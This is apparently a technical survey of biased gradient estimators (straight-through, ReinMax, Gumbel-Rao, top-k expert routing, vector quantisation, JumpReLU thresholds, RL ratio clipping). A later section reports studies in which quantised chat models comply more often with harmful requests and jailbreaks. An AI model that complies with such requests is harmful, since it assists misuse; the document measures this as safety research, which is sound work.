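Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise Gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ) to each score, with uᵢ uniform between 0 and 1, and picks the option with the highest total. This selects option i with probability exactly πᵢ. The backward pass uses a smoothed version of the same noisy choice:

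ĝ = (1/τ)(diag(s) − ssᵀ) ∇f(D), with s = softmax((θ + G)/τ)

where τ is the temperature.

ReinMax, which Liu and colleagues introduced, approximates fᵢ − fⱼ with the average of the slopes at the two options. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* writes it in a simple form:

ĝ = ½(diag(π) − ππᵀ) ∇f(D) + ½(D − π)(D − π)ᵀ ∇f(D)

The first term is half the categorical STE. ReinMax is unbiased for quadratic losses, while the categorical STE is unbiased only for linear ones. With two options, the ReinMax formula reduces to DARN.

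### A three-option example

The three options output 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The target is 1, so the squared-error losses are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The table gives the average gradient for each of the three scores, along with the squared bias and the variance, each summed over the scores.

| Estimator | Average gradient | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
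| Exact gradient | (0.075, −0.105, 0.030) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Categorical STE | (0.105, −0.027, −0.078) | 0.019 | 0.121 | 0.140 |
| ReinMax | (0.075, −0.105, 0.030) | 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | (0.075, −0.105, 0.030) | 0 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The STE's gradient estimate has the wrong sign for the third option. The average output is 0.7, which is below the target, so the STE makes the option that outputs 2 more likely, even though an output of 2 has as high a loss as an output of 0. ReinMax removes this bias, but with a single draw it is less accurate than the STE. With five draws the two are about equal, and with more draws ReinMax is better. REINFORCE does best here because there is only one random choice.

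For straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, lowering the temperature again reduces bias but increases variance. Near zero temperature, the backward slope is almost zero unless the two highest noisy scores nearly tie. When they do, either option is equally likely to win, so the average weights their slopes equally, as ReinMax does. In this example the average therefore approaches the exact gradient as τ falls. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, argue that some bias remains even at zero temperature unless the model is certain of its choice. Their argument rests on an upper bound, which can't show that bias remains. At zero temperature, the bias disappears for quadratic losses, but some generally remains for other losses.

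Many noise draws lead to the same choice. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, therefore average the backward slope over K noise draws that agree with the sampled choice, without evaluating the loss again. Their Gumbel-Rao estimator has the same average as straight-through Gumbel-Softmax and never a higher mean squared error. For a batch of B examples its variance is

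V₁/(BK) + V₂/B

where V₁ comes from the noise once the choice is fixed and V₂ comes from the choice itself. Raising K reduces only the first term, so it helps most with small batches.

### Bias and variance in practice

Liu and colleagues compared the estimators on variational autoencoders that generate handwritten digits. One had four variables with eight options each, few enough to compute the exact gradient, and ReinMax's gradients were closer to the exact direction throughout training. Over six code sizes, the final training loss averaged 116.7 for the STE, 105.2 for straight-through Gumbel-Softmax and 103.2 for ReinMax. Unbiased methods based on REINFORCE did better on simpler problems, with fewer variables or larger batches.

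ReinMax is less biased than the STE but noisier. On the smallest autoencoder, *Beyond ReinMax* measured a standard deviation of 7.40 for ReinMax and 2.73 for the STE. Most of the difference comes from the part of ReinMax whose backward slope depends on the sampled choice. The paper proposes two ways to reduce this noise. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy part with a Gumbel-Rao estimate. ReinMax-CV keeps it but subtracts a correlated estimate and adds back an approximation of that estimate's average. Both had lower variance than ReinMax and somewhat more bias. In theory, ReinMax-CV should add no bias, but the usual Gumbel-Rao code ignores one of the derivatives.

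| Variables and options | STE | ReinMax | ReinMax-Rao | ReinMax-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 variables, 8 options | 136.40 | 125.08 | 125.31 | 124.94 |
| 24 variables, 4 options | 112.21 | 99.88 | 100.41 | 100.19 |
| 12 variables, 16 options | 113.31 | 97.98 | 97.62 | 98.21 |
| 8 variables, 64 options | 113.97 | 101.09 | 100.24 | 100.66 |

These are training losses, so lower is better. Replacing the STE with ReinMax lowers the loss by 11 to 15 points, while the variance reductions change it by less than one point in either direction. ReinMax-Rao did best with many options per variable.

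A less biased estimator can give worse results. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* used gradient estimators to steer an image generator towards a text prompt. Each image consisted of 576 codes with 16,384 options per code, and the plain STE did much better than the less biased ReinMax. But the STE did substantially worse than the strongest alternatives when the estimators guided a weak model through Sudoku puzzles.

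Liu and colleagues found that the best backward temperature depends on the estimator: 1 or more for the STE and ReinMax, and 1 or less for straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* uses separate temperatures for sampling and for the backward slope. On a binary network that classifies pictures of clothing, the best values were 0.1 for sampling and 0.7 for the backward pass. In an autoencoder with eight options per variable, the method used the equivalent of 7.9, while the other estimators left many unused. Changing the sampling temperature also changes the expected loss, so differences in gradient bias don't fully explain these gains.

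### The gradient that top-k routing drops

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router gives each expert a score rᵢ for every token. Softmax turns the scores into weights πᵢ, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. Its output is

y = Σ πⱼfⱼ(x), summed over the selected experts

where fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j. The scores affect y in two ways, by setting the weights of the selected experts and by determining which experts the layer selects. Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMoE*, write the derivative as a sum of these two effects. Conventional training keeps the first term and drops the second.

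For a single token, the dropped term is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in the scores rarely changes the ranking. The conventional gradient is therefore the exact derivative of the deterministic loss. It is biased only relative to the expected loss of a router that chooses at random. With one expert per token, that gradient is

∂E[L]/∂rᵢ = Σⱼ πⱼ · ∂Lⱼ/∂rᵢ + Σⱼ Lⱼ · ∂πⱼ/∂rᵢ

where Lⱼ is the loss when expert j processes the token. The second sum is the part that conventional training leaves out.

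Suppose two experts output 1 and 5, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the target is 2. Expert 1 gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, with a loss of 0.98. Expert 2 gives 0.4 × 5 = 2, with a loss of 0. Top-1 routing picks expert 1, and the conventional gradient for its score is

(0.6 − 2) × 1 × 0.24 = −0.336

where 0.24 is the slope of the softmax weight. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of expert 1, since a larger weight would bring its output closer to 2. For a random router, the first sum is −0.202 and the second is +0.235. The total is +0.034, so the score of expert 1 should fall.

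### Restoring the router's gradient

REINFORCE would restore the missing term without bias, but *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (Liu, Gao and Chen, 2023) reports that estimators of this kind have worked poorly for expert routing. The categorical STE needs the outputs of all the experts, which removes the saving in computation that makes these models attractive. The paper's method, SparseMixer, needs only the output of the expert that ran.

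SparseMixer compares the expert's output with no output. This is valid because subtracting the same number from every Lⱼ leaves the second sum unchanged. If the loss were linear in the expert's output, the second sum would then equal the first, and dropping the second sum would only halve the router's gradient, which a higher learning rate could correct. The bias that matters therefore comes from the curvature of the loss, as it does for a binary unit.

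SparseMixer accounts for curvature by taking the slope of the loss at half the expert's output. This midpoint rule is exact for quadratic losses, so it gives the correct 0.235 in the example. But it requires the layer to output half its normal value during training, so SparseMixer uses the midpoint only when the randomly chosen expert is not the highest-scoring one.

Liu, Gao and Chen tested SparseMixer on Switch Transformers, which use one expert per token. The table gives English-to-German translation quality (BLEU) and average scores on the GLUE language tasks.

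| Experts | BLEU, Switch | BLEU, SparseMixer | GLUE, Switch | GLUE, SparseMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.17 | 28.72 | 87.62 | 88.31 |
| 4 | 28.05 | 28.61 | 87.02 | 87.63 |
| 8 | 27.99 | 28.12 | 87.27 | 87.71 |

In translation, SparseMixer matched Switch's training performance with 40% to 50% fewer updates and no measurable extra time per update. A model without experts scored 28.33 BLEU in translation, still ahead of SparseMixer with eight experts, and 87.37 on GLUE. The models were small, and adding experts made overfitting worse.

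In *GRIN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a second version, SparseMixer-v2, at a larger scale. They trained two language models with 16 experts of 0.9 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens, one with SparseMixer-v2 and the other with conventional routing. The conventional model was ahead for the first 0.5 trillion tokens, but SparseMixer-v2 did better later. They then used the method for a model with 42 billion parameters, of which 6.6 billion are active for each token. It averaged 79.6 on a range of benchmarks, against 78.5 for a 14-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same data. That comparison is weak evidence about the estimator because the two models have different architectures. The controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient either, because SparseMixer-v2 picks experts at random during training, and some of its advantage may come from trying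 more combinations of experts.

Other methods give every expert's score a gradient. DenseMixer runs all the experts during training but uses only the top k for the output. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) contrasts its straight-through gradient with the conventional one. The sum over selected experts becomes a sum over all N:

∂L/∂rᵢ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂y · fⱼ(x)) · ∂πⱼ/∂rᵢ

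In the two-expert example this gives −1.4 × (1 − 5) × 0.24 = 1.344. The sign is now right, but the gradient is 40 times as large as the random router's. *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Panda et al., 2025) avoids running the extra experts by replacing each missing output with a running average of that expert's earlier outputs, and reports better training than with conventional routing.

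ProbMoE instead samples a set of exactly k experts and computes each expert's exact probability mⱼ of being in the set. For example, if three experts have odds of 3, 1 and 1 and the router picks two, the three possible pairs have relative weights 3, 3 and 1. The first expert is in the set with probability 6/7, and each of the others with probability 4/7. The backward pass treats these probabilities as a stand-in for the sampled choice zⱼ, which is 1 for selected experts and 0 for the rest. The derivative of expert j's routing weight is then

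zⱼ · ∂πⱼ/∂rᵢ + πⱼ · ∂mⱼ/∂rᵢ

(The paper prints mⱼ instead of zⱼ in the first term, which does not follow from its definition of the weights.) The second term is nonzero for unselected experts too, so computing it in full requires their outputs. In a synthetic test, Zhao and colleagues found lower gradient variance than with DenseMixer.

Straight-through routing is also used in very large models. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter-scale model that keeps top-k selection in the forward pass and sends gradients through a softmax with its own temperature in the backward pass. *Principled Top-$k$ Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) criticises many router gradients as heuristics that ignore unselected experts or use a different selection rule in training than in deployment. Its unbiased estimator combines backpropagation with a single-sample REINFORCE term.

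### Copying gradients past a codebook

A vector-quantised autoencoder compresses an image into entries from a learned codebook. The encoder produces a vector z, the quantiser replaces it with the nearest code e, and the decoder reconstructs the image from e. The nearest code does not change when z moves slightly, so the encoder has no useful gradient. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) applies the identity STE to vectors by copying the decoder's gradient from e to z unchanged.

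The copied gradient bypasses the codebook, so the codes need a loss of their own. Training adds

‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

where sg marks a value that backpropagation treats as constant. The first term moves the code towards the encoder's output, and the second keeps the encoder's output near its code.

Every vector that maps to the same code is replaced by that code, so copying ignores where the vector was. The rotation trick, which Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, uses the position. It writes the code as a rotated and rescaled version of the encoder's output,

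e = (‖e‖/‖z‖) · Rz

and treats the rotation R and the scale as constants in the backward pass. If g is the gradient at e, the encoder receives (‖e‖/‖z‖)Rᵀg instead of g.

For example, two encoder outputs, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both map to the code (1, 0), and the decoder's gradient for each is (−1, 0). Copying this gradient moves both outputs to the right by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change. The rotation trick moves each output outward along its own direction, so they spread apart. If the gradient were (1, 0), the trick would move them closer together. The trick can therefore push some outputs towards other codes.

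Fifty and colleagues tested the trick in 11 training set-ups and found better reconstructions, more codes in use and smaller quantisation errors. These results do not show that the trick has less bias, because better use of the codebook alone could explain the improvement.

When a model outputs probabilities for the codes, another option is to avoid choosing a single code. Zhu and colleagues feed later networks the probability-weighted average of the code vectors, called a soft embedding. They bound the resulting error in the loss by half the loss's maximum curvature times the variance of the code vectors. If the most likely code has probability 1 − δ, the error is at most proportional to δ, so it is small when the model is nearly certain. They used soft embeddings to fine-tune single-step image generators, which usually assign one code a probability close to 1.

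### The threshold of a JumpReLU autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder describes a language model's internal activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each feature. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each feature a trainable threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

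Here z is the feature's input. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active feature. On a single example, a small change in θ almost never switches a feature on or off, so the derivative with respect to θ is zero.

The population loss does have a slope, because a higher threshold switches off the examples that lie just above it. Let p(θ) be the density of inputs at the threshold, and let B be the average amount by which switching the feature on reduces the reconstruction error there. Then

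∂E[L]/∂θ = p(θ) · (B − λ)

If the feature is worth more than its penalty, raising the threshold increases the loss. Few examples lie exactly at the threshold, so training uses those within a window of width ε around it. The step's pseudo-derivative with respect to θ becomes

−(1/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε)

where K is 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere. JumpReLU jumps from 0 to θ instead of from 0 to 1, so its pseudo-derivative is θ times as large:

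−(θ/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε)

Averaging the step's pseudo-derivative over a batch gives minus the share of examples in the window divided by ε. Apart from the sign, this is a standard kernel estimate of the density p(θ). The gradient of the reconstruction term is also approximate, because backpropagation uses the slope of the error at the current output instead of the effect of turning the feature on or off. For squared error, this overstates the feature's benefit just below the threshold and understates it just above. In a narrow window the two errors cancel, for the same reason as in Gumbel-Softmax at low temperature.

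The window width sets the trade-off between bias and variance. The table gives the bias and standard deviation of the density estimate, as percentages of the true density, for normally distributed inputs with standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2 and a batch of 4,096 examples.

| Width ε | Average number of examples in the window | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | below 0.1% | 213% |
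| 0.1 | 22 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 1 | 248 | 12% | 7% |
| 2 | 644 | 46% | 5% |

At the narrowest width, the threshold gets no gradient in about 80% of batches, which makes its gradient estimate noisy. Averaging over many steps removes this noise but not the bias from a wide window, so a window that is somewhat too narrow is usually safer than one that is too wide.

The width also shifts the threshold that training settles on. Suppose the activation vector is z times a feature direction of length 1, so switching the feature on removes an error of z². The best threshold is √λ, but if the density is flat near the threshold, the kernel gradient is zero at about √λ + ε/8. With λ = 4, the threshold settles at about 2.01 for ε = 0.1 and 2.13 for ε = 1. The result therefore depends little on ε as long as the window is narrow compared with the threshold.

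Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a width of 0.001 after rescaling the activation vectors to an average squared length of 1. They found that this value worked well across different models and layers, which suggests that the width doesn't need precise tuning for each one once the scale is fixed. The value can't be compared directly with the widths in the table, because the inputs to each feature have a different spread. Their autoencoders reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B at least as well as two recent alternatives with the same number of active features.

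Their method applies the pseudo-derivative only to the threshold. The encoder weights that produce z receive the ordinary derivative, which is 1 for active features and 0 for inactive ones. As in top-k routing, this derivative omits how the weights affect which features are active. The penalty on the number of active features therefore trains the thresholds but gives the encoder weights no direct gradient.

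## Whether the bias changes what a large model is trained to do

Gradient bias could make a large model's training follow a different objective, minimise the intended objective poorly, or favour one solution over others that minimise it equally well. The last effect doesn't show in the training loss, so we can't tell from the small gaps in loss between quantised and full-precision language models whether the bias changes behaviour.

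### A wrong objective, poor minimisation and a choice of solution

An objective is wrong if its optimum is not what the developers want. Suppose a training task gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 25% chance of guessing an answer correctly, it averages 0.25 points by guessing and 0 by saying it doesn't know. Even exact gradients would train the model to guess, so a better gradient estimator would not help.

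Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses one point. A guess now scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, so the best policy is never to guess on these questions. If a constant bias stops training while the model still guesses 10% of the time, its average score is −0.05 instead of 0. The objective is correct, but training has not fully optimised it, and a more accurate gradient would fix the problem.

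Gradient bias can affect which of several solutions training reaches. Suppose a model scores each request as us + vt and refuses if the score exceeds 0.4, where s is 1 if the request contains alarming words and 0 otherwise, and t is 1 if it has a harmful aim and 0 otherwise. In the training data, harmful requests have both features and a target score of 1, while harmless requests have neither and a target of 0. Any weights with u + v = 1 fit these data perfectly. Starting from zero, training with exact gradients changes both weights equally and ends at u = v = 0.5. If a surrogate derivative makes the gradient for v a quarter of that for u, training ends at u = 0.8 and v = 0.2.

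Both models have zero loss, and more test data of the same kind would not reveal a difference between them. But they respond differently to a harmful request phrased in innocent words. The first scores it 0.5 and refuses, while the second scores it 0.2 and complies.

Exact gradient descent also favours some solutions, so an estimator's preference for certain solutions is not necessarily a fault. Shekhovtsov and Yanush cite a result that mirror descent tends to find the solution closest to its starting point under its measure of distance. When that measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they expect the identity STE for binary weights to favour solutions whose weights stay more random, which would make the network's predictions more diverse.

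### The case for concern

An argument that gradient bias changes what a large model does needs five premises:

1. The bias is systematic.
2. It does not average out during training.
3. It changes where training ends.
4. The end points differ in behaviour and not only in loss.
5. The effect survives at the scale of large models.

The evidence is good for small networks with random units, but it becomes much weaker once the argument turns to behaviour and scale.

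### Is the bias systematic, and does it average out?

In networks with random units, the bias is clearly systematic, as the x² example and the text autoencoders with short codes showed.

The best objection concerns deterministic weight rounding, which is common in language models. The derivative with respect to each rounded weight is exact, so whether the update is biased depends on which gradient it is compared with. The objection doesn't apply to rounded activations.

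Larger batches don't remove a bias, but the bias can change sign as the weights move. For a randomly rounded weight, the bias calculated earlier is negative in the lower half of the gap between two levels and positive in the upper half, so the errors largely cancel when the latent weight crosses several levels.

The errors from the biased gradient estimator did not fully cancel in the text autoencoders, where the loss fell quickly after the switch to an unbiased one. It is unknown whether such errors accumulate or cancel over a language model's training run.

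### Does it change where training ends?

The clearest example is the variational autoencoder mentioned earlier, whose STE lacked a factor of 2. Its loss is R + K, where R is the reconstruction error and K is the term that keeps the code close to a fixed distribution, called the prior. The missing factor changes the encoder's gradient to

½∇R + ∇K = ½∇(R + 2K)

The encoder therefore trains as if K had twice its intended weight. The decoder affects only R and still receives the correct gradient. If the STE is otherwise exact, the encoder and decoder converge to a minimum of R + 2K instead of R + K.

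For example, suppose the code is a single bit, the prior gives each value probability ½, and a wrong bit adds 2 to the reconstruction error. With the correct gradient, the encoder learns to choose the right bit with probability 0.881. With the factor missing, it learns a probability of 0.731, which is closer to the prior's ½, and the loss is 0.649 instead of 0.566. More training would not help, because the biased gradient is zero at 0.731. This would explain why the misscaled version's training loss stayed higher in Shekhovtsov and Yanush's experiments.

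Unusually, the bias here amounts to a wrong objective that can be written down. Gygax and Zenke found that surrogate gradients in deterministic networks are generally not the gradient of any function, so there is generally no such objective for those networks.

The missing factor was a mistake that is easy to correct, and it would do little harm in ordinary language-model pretraining, where a single loss supplies nearly the whole gradient and Adam largely cancels a constant factor. It could still cause harm if the model has another loss term whose gradient bypasses the estimator, such as a penalty that makes a router use its experts evenly.

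Shekhovtsov and Yanush object more generally that optimisation succeeded and the bias was "tolerable", because their binary networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that training minimised the loss well in those networks. The bias could still favour some solutions over others, because the two refusal models above also fit their training data perfectly.

### Do the end points differ in behaviour?

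Two models can have the same loss and still give different answers. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with a 49-billion-parameter language model. After ordinary QAT with 4-bit rounding, the model's loss on held-out text was 0.408, the same as the original model's. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities was 0.311, so the predictions had changed considerably.

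The estimator is unlikely to explain the divergence. Xin and colleagues also trained a 4-bit copy to imitate the original model's output probabilities, and the divergence fell to 0.004. The divergence therefore came mostly from the training target, and a 4-bit model can closely match the original. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, quantization-aware training lowered the score on a mathematics competition from 63.5% to 46.1%, while rounding without further training gave 58.7%. Xin and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, which predated the model's reinforcement learning.

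Comparisons of refusal have a similar problem. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two chat models complied with harmful instructions after different kinds of quantisation. The table gives the compliance rates when quantisation used ten harmless conversations as data.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 4-bit | Llama-2-7B, 8-bit | Gemma-7B, 4-bit | Gemma-7B, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
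| LLM-QAT, which trains all weights | 16.9% | 15.1% | 20.7% | 18.4% |
| AQLM, rounding followed by fine-tuning | 18.5% | 17.1% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| QLoRA, which trains small added matrices | 42.3% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 37.1% |

At full precision, the rates were 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. Fine-tuning is a more likely cause of the increase under QAT than the STE's bias, since even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a full-precision model's refusals. The gap between levels is about 17 times smaller with 8 bits than with 4, so the bias should be far smaller too, yet the rates hardly change. And QLoRA has the highest rates, though it needs no straight-through step because it keeps the rounded weights fixed and trains unrounded matrices.

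Reviews of this literature don't clearly rank QAT and rounding after training on safety either. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that earlier work found QAT tends to weaken safety training, while results for rounding after training are inconclusive. Chen and colleagues conclude that QAT generally preserves more safety than rounding after training if the data are harmless.

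### What lower precision does without the estimator

Rounding a finished model involves no surrogate derivative, so it shows the effect of reduced precision alone. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) tested 11 models rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ or AWQ, another standard method. In seven of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by about 12 to 68 percentage points, although their general quality looked acceptable.

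The direction of the change varies between models. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), compared with 45.0% for the original. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

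Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size. On average, these hardly changed compliance, while reversing the real errors tended to reverse the effect. Adding only half the real error to Llama's weights raised its loss by 0.005 nats per token but lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 percentage points. A small, specific change in the weights can therefore alter refusal while leaving the loss almost unchanged. Different estimators also produce different rounded weights, so they could plausibly alter refusal too, though in an unpredictable direction.

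Other behaviours change less consistently. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. Rounding to 4 bits raised compliance with harmful requests by 2.6 percentage points, as measured by automatic labels corrected with human ones. An automatic keyword search had suggested a 4.7-point fall in refusals, so the choice of measurement can matter as much as the effect of rounding.

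Abbas and colleagues found no significant change at 4 bits on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports lower scores for quantised models on the same test. Abbas and colleagues also measured 80 changes in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of these, 11 were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and those 11 had no consistent direction.

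### An experiment that would isolate the estimator

None of these comparisons changes only the estimator. The closest is *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026), which trained small models to copy one token from a list of eight. For each of three random seeds, it compared a full-precision model rounded after training with models trained by QAT from the same starting weights. Changing 16 weights damaged the QAT models less than the rounded ones in all 12 comparisons. The study lacks a second estimator, as in the last row of this table.

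| Run | Forward pass in training | Backward pass | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full precision | Exact | Full precision |
| B | Full precision | Exact | Rounded |
| C | Rounded | STE | Rounded |
| D | Rounded | Unbiased estimator | Rounded |

All four runs would start from the same weights and use the same data in the same order. The difference between A and B measures the effect of precision, and the difference between B and C measures the effect of training with rounding. Only the difference between C and D isolates the effect of the estimator. Runs C and D should round at random during training, so that their expected loss has a true gradient.

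An unbiased gradient is practical to compute only when few values are random, so the experiment would have to begin with a small model and one quantised layer. Researchers should compare C and D at equal loss, to distinguish a tendency towards certain solutions from poor minimisation of the loss. They should also repeat each run with several seeds, because two STE runs with different seeds would differ somewhat. They could also adapt Kaya's method of scaling the error by adding half or twice the measured bias to the unbiased gradient and checking whether behaviour changes in proportion.

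Detecting small effects would take many test prompts. In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B, about 18% of labels differed between the original and the 4-bit copy, and 562 prompts gave a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. A margin of one point would take about 6,900 prompts.

### Does the effect survive at scale?

There is no direct evidence, because nobody has isolated the effect of the bias in a small language model. The indirect evidence mostly suggests that the effect would shrink as models grow. In theory, the straight-through estimator's bias falls as layers get wider, at least at initialisation. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* cites a finding that larger models behave more consistently across quantisation methods, while smaller ones differ more on safety.

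Lower precision can also leave refusal almost unchanged. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for harmful requests of 88.9% in BF16, 89.7% in an 8-bit format and 88.5% in NVFP4. For harmless requests, compliance rates were 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.1%. The estimator could still have an effect that such averages don't show, since Kaya found that even 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts without changing the overall rate.

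### Clipping in policy-gradient methods

Reinforcement learning (RL) also trains language models with biased gradients. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. To reuse the same answers for several updates, PPO and GRPO, two common policy-gradient methods, use the ratio r between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token they maximise

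min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is positive for better-than-average answers and negative for worse ones. The gradient is zero once r exceeds 1 + ε for a good answer, or falls below 1 − ε for a bad one. On the first update every ratio is 1 if both probabilities come from the same calculation, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping then leaves the gradient unchanged.

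*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the lower clipping limit makes a model's outputs more varied and the upper limit makes them less varied. A plausible reason is that the limits mostly affect rare tokens. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at probability 0.01 gets no further push above 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit.

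### Mismatch between sampling and training

RL systems usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. Rounding differences make the two assign different probabilities to the same token. Suppose two answers both earn a reward of 1, so the true gradient is zero. The training program gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampling program gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Without a baseline, REINFORCE's average gradient for the first answer's score is

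0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

so training favours the answer that the sampling program produces too often. Multiplying each term by the training probability divided by the sampling probability, here 0.833 and 1.25, removes the bias. These ratios can become very large, so many systems cap them. A cap of 1.1 in this example leaves a bias of 0.03.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested the effect on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time. With BF16 and no correction, training accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16, a 16-bit format with finer precision but a smaller range than BF16, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller, and accuracy reached about 99%.

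Mixture-of-experts models are more difficult, because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three such models in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. On the smallest, average accuracy was 31.0% both without a correction and with FP16, 32.5% with exact ratios, and 34.8% with their method, which caps the ratio more tightly for tokens the model is confident about. Exact ratios are unbiased for each token, so variance probably explains why they did worse than the capped ratios.

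Accuracy depended more on which tokens were truncated than on how many. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated 4.3% of tokens, close to the 3.8% for Yu and colleagues' method, but it lowered accuracy from the untrained model's 28.9% to 8.9%. The fixed cap acted mainly on tokens the model was uncertain about.

### How the biases compare

These biases have no common unit, so the table compares their reported effects.

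| Source of bias | Reported effect | How to remove it for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| STE with 4-bit weights and activations | At most the 4% to 7% gap in perplexity at 800 million parameters | No practical method at this size |
| Clipping in PPO and GRPO | More or less varied outputs, depending on the limit | One update per set of answers |
| Different sampling and training programs | From a few points of accuracy to collapse | Exact ratios, or programs that agree exactly |

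Precision mismatch has caused the most visible damage, and clipping has the best-documented effect on behaviour. Researchers could establish both because they could remove the bias and retrain the model.

In quantised models, training with rounding can also reduce the mismatch between the trained model and the deployed one. *QATFactory* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model by RL in BF16 and then rounded it to NVFP4, which lowered its average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 52.1% to 48.1%. Using NVFP4 during RL gave 50.8%, so any bias added by the backward pass lowered accuracy less than the mismatch did.
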